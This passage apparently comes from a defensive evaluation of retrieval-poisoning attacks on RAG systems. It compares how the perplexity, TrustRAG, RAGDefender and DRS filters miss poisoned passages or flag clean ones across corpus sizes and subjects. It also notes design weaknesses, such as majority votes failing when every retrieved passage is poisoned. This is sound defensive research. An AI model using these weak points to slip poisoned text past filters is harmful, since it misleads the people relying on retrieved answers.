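Thornton's results on FEVER fit the competition account. In the full corpus, the retriever returned the poisoned texts for 50% to 70% of harmless questions. In a later run with 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles, it returned them for an average of 92% to 100%, even when counting only the top five results. The later run also used more scenarios, so corpus size may not be the only cause of the difference.

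Poisoned passages also make up a larger share of a smaller corpus. Five passages for each of 100 questions are about 0.02% of the full NQ corpus but 2% of the smaller one. This hardly affects a filter that checks only ten retrieved passages, but it greatly affects one that scans the whole corpus. For example, a detector that catches all six poisoned texts in a corpus and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% has an F1 of 0.15 with 67,941 clean documents and 0.004 with 2.7 million, although it is equally accurate in both. F1 scores from small and large corpora can't be compared unless the share of poison is the same.

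A filter's threshold may also need to change with the corpus. As the corpus grows, the best clean match gets closer to the question. If similarities followed a normal distribution, the highest of 24,000 would typically lie about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 2.7 million about 4.9. A filter that flags unusually similar passages, as one of RAGuard's tests does, could therefore wrongly flag many clean passages in the larger corpus if the operator kept the old threshold.

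However, a larger corpus doesn't automatically provide more data for setting thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym retrieved ten passages for each of their 20 calibration questions, so even a corpus a hundred times larger would have given them only 200 passages unless they added more questions.

DRS also depends on how many documents it is fitted to. In the draft where DRS removed nearly all the clean NQ passages, Kumar and Sahaym had fitted it to 199 passages with 384-dimensional embeddings. After subtracting their average, 199 points can vary in at most 198 directions, so at least 186 directions showed no variation. New clean passages do vary in those directions, so DRS treated them as outliers. With the 1,536-dimensional embeddings Thornton used, a company with 1,000 documents would have this problem even if it fitted DRS to all of them.

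### Results that carry over to specialised corpora

Kumar and Sahaym's four corpora show how differently one filter can behave on different subjects. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the FPR, at the filter's own threshold, for PoisonedRAG passages that contain the target question:

| Filter | General (NQ) | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100%, 0.5% | 6.2%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.5% | 55.1%, 0.0% |
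| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0%, 14.9% | 0.0%, 1.4% | 0.9%, 66.5% | 0.4%, 14.7% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5%, 2.5% | 0.0%, 5.5% | 8.1%, 11.9% | 33.9%, 2.9% |

TrustRAG's miss rate is close to zero everywhere because the attacker supplies five similar passages whatever the subject. The miss rate should stay low on another specialised corpus if the attacker uses the same method. TrustRAG's FPR depends on how similar the clean passages are to each other, and ranges from 1.4% to 66.5%. An operator with financial reports who tested TrustRAG on NQ would have got the right miss rate but a badly misleading FPR.

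The perplexity filter's results are harder to explain. Only the NQ poison is Zou and colleagues' own text, so NQ differs from the other datasets in who wrote the poison as well as in subject. The medical and financial poison came from the same template, though, and the filter missed 6.2% of the medical poison and all of the financial poison. The clean text probably explains part of this difference. Company reports are full of figures and fragments that GPT-2 predicts poorly, which raises the filter's threshold, while medical abstracts are more uniform prose.

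Weaknesses that follow from a defence's design are the safest findings to apply elsewhere. A majority vote fails when all five votes are poisoned, whether the corpus contains contracts or trivia, and a clustering filter can't match a poisoned passage with another when only one is retrieved. The reasoning behind RobustRAG's certificate also holds on any corpus, though the certificate may cover far fewer questions where documents rarely repeat each other.

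An operator needs to remeasure the false positive rate, accuracy without an attack, how often poisoned text reaches the prompt, and any benefit that depends on what the answering model learned in training.

The FPR is the easiest of these to measure because it requires no attack. An operator could run the filter on the passages retrieved for 1,000 past questions, with the usual reranker in place, and count how many it flags. With five passages per question, a measured rate of 1% would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.3% if the passages were independent, and a somewhat wider interval in practice. Someone would have to check at least the flagged passages by hand, because the method works only if the passages are clean.
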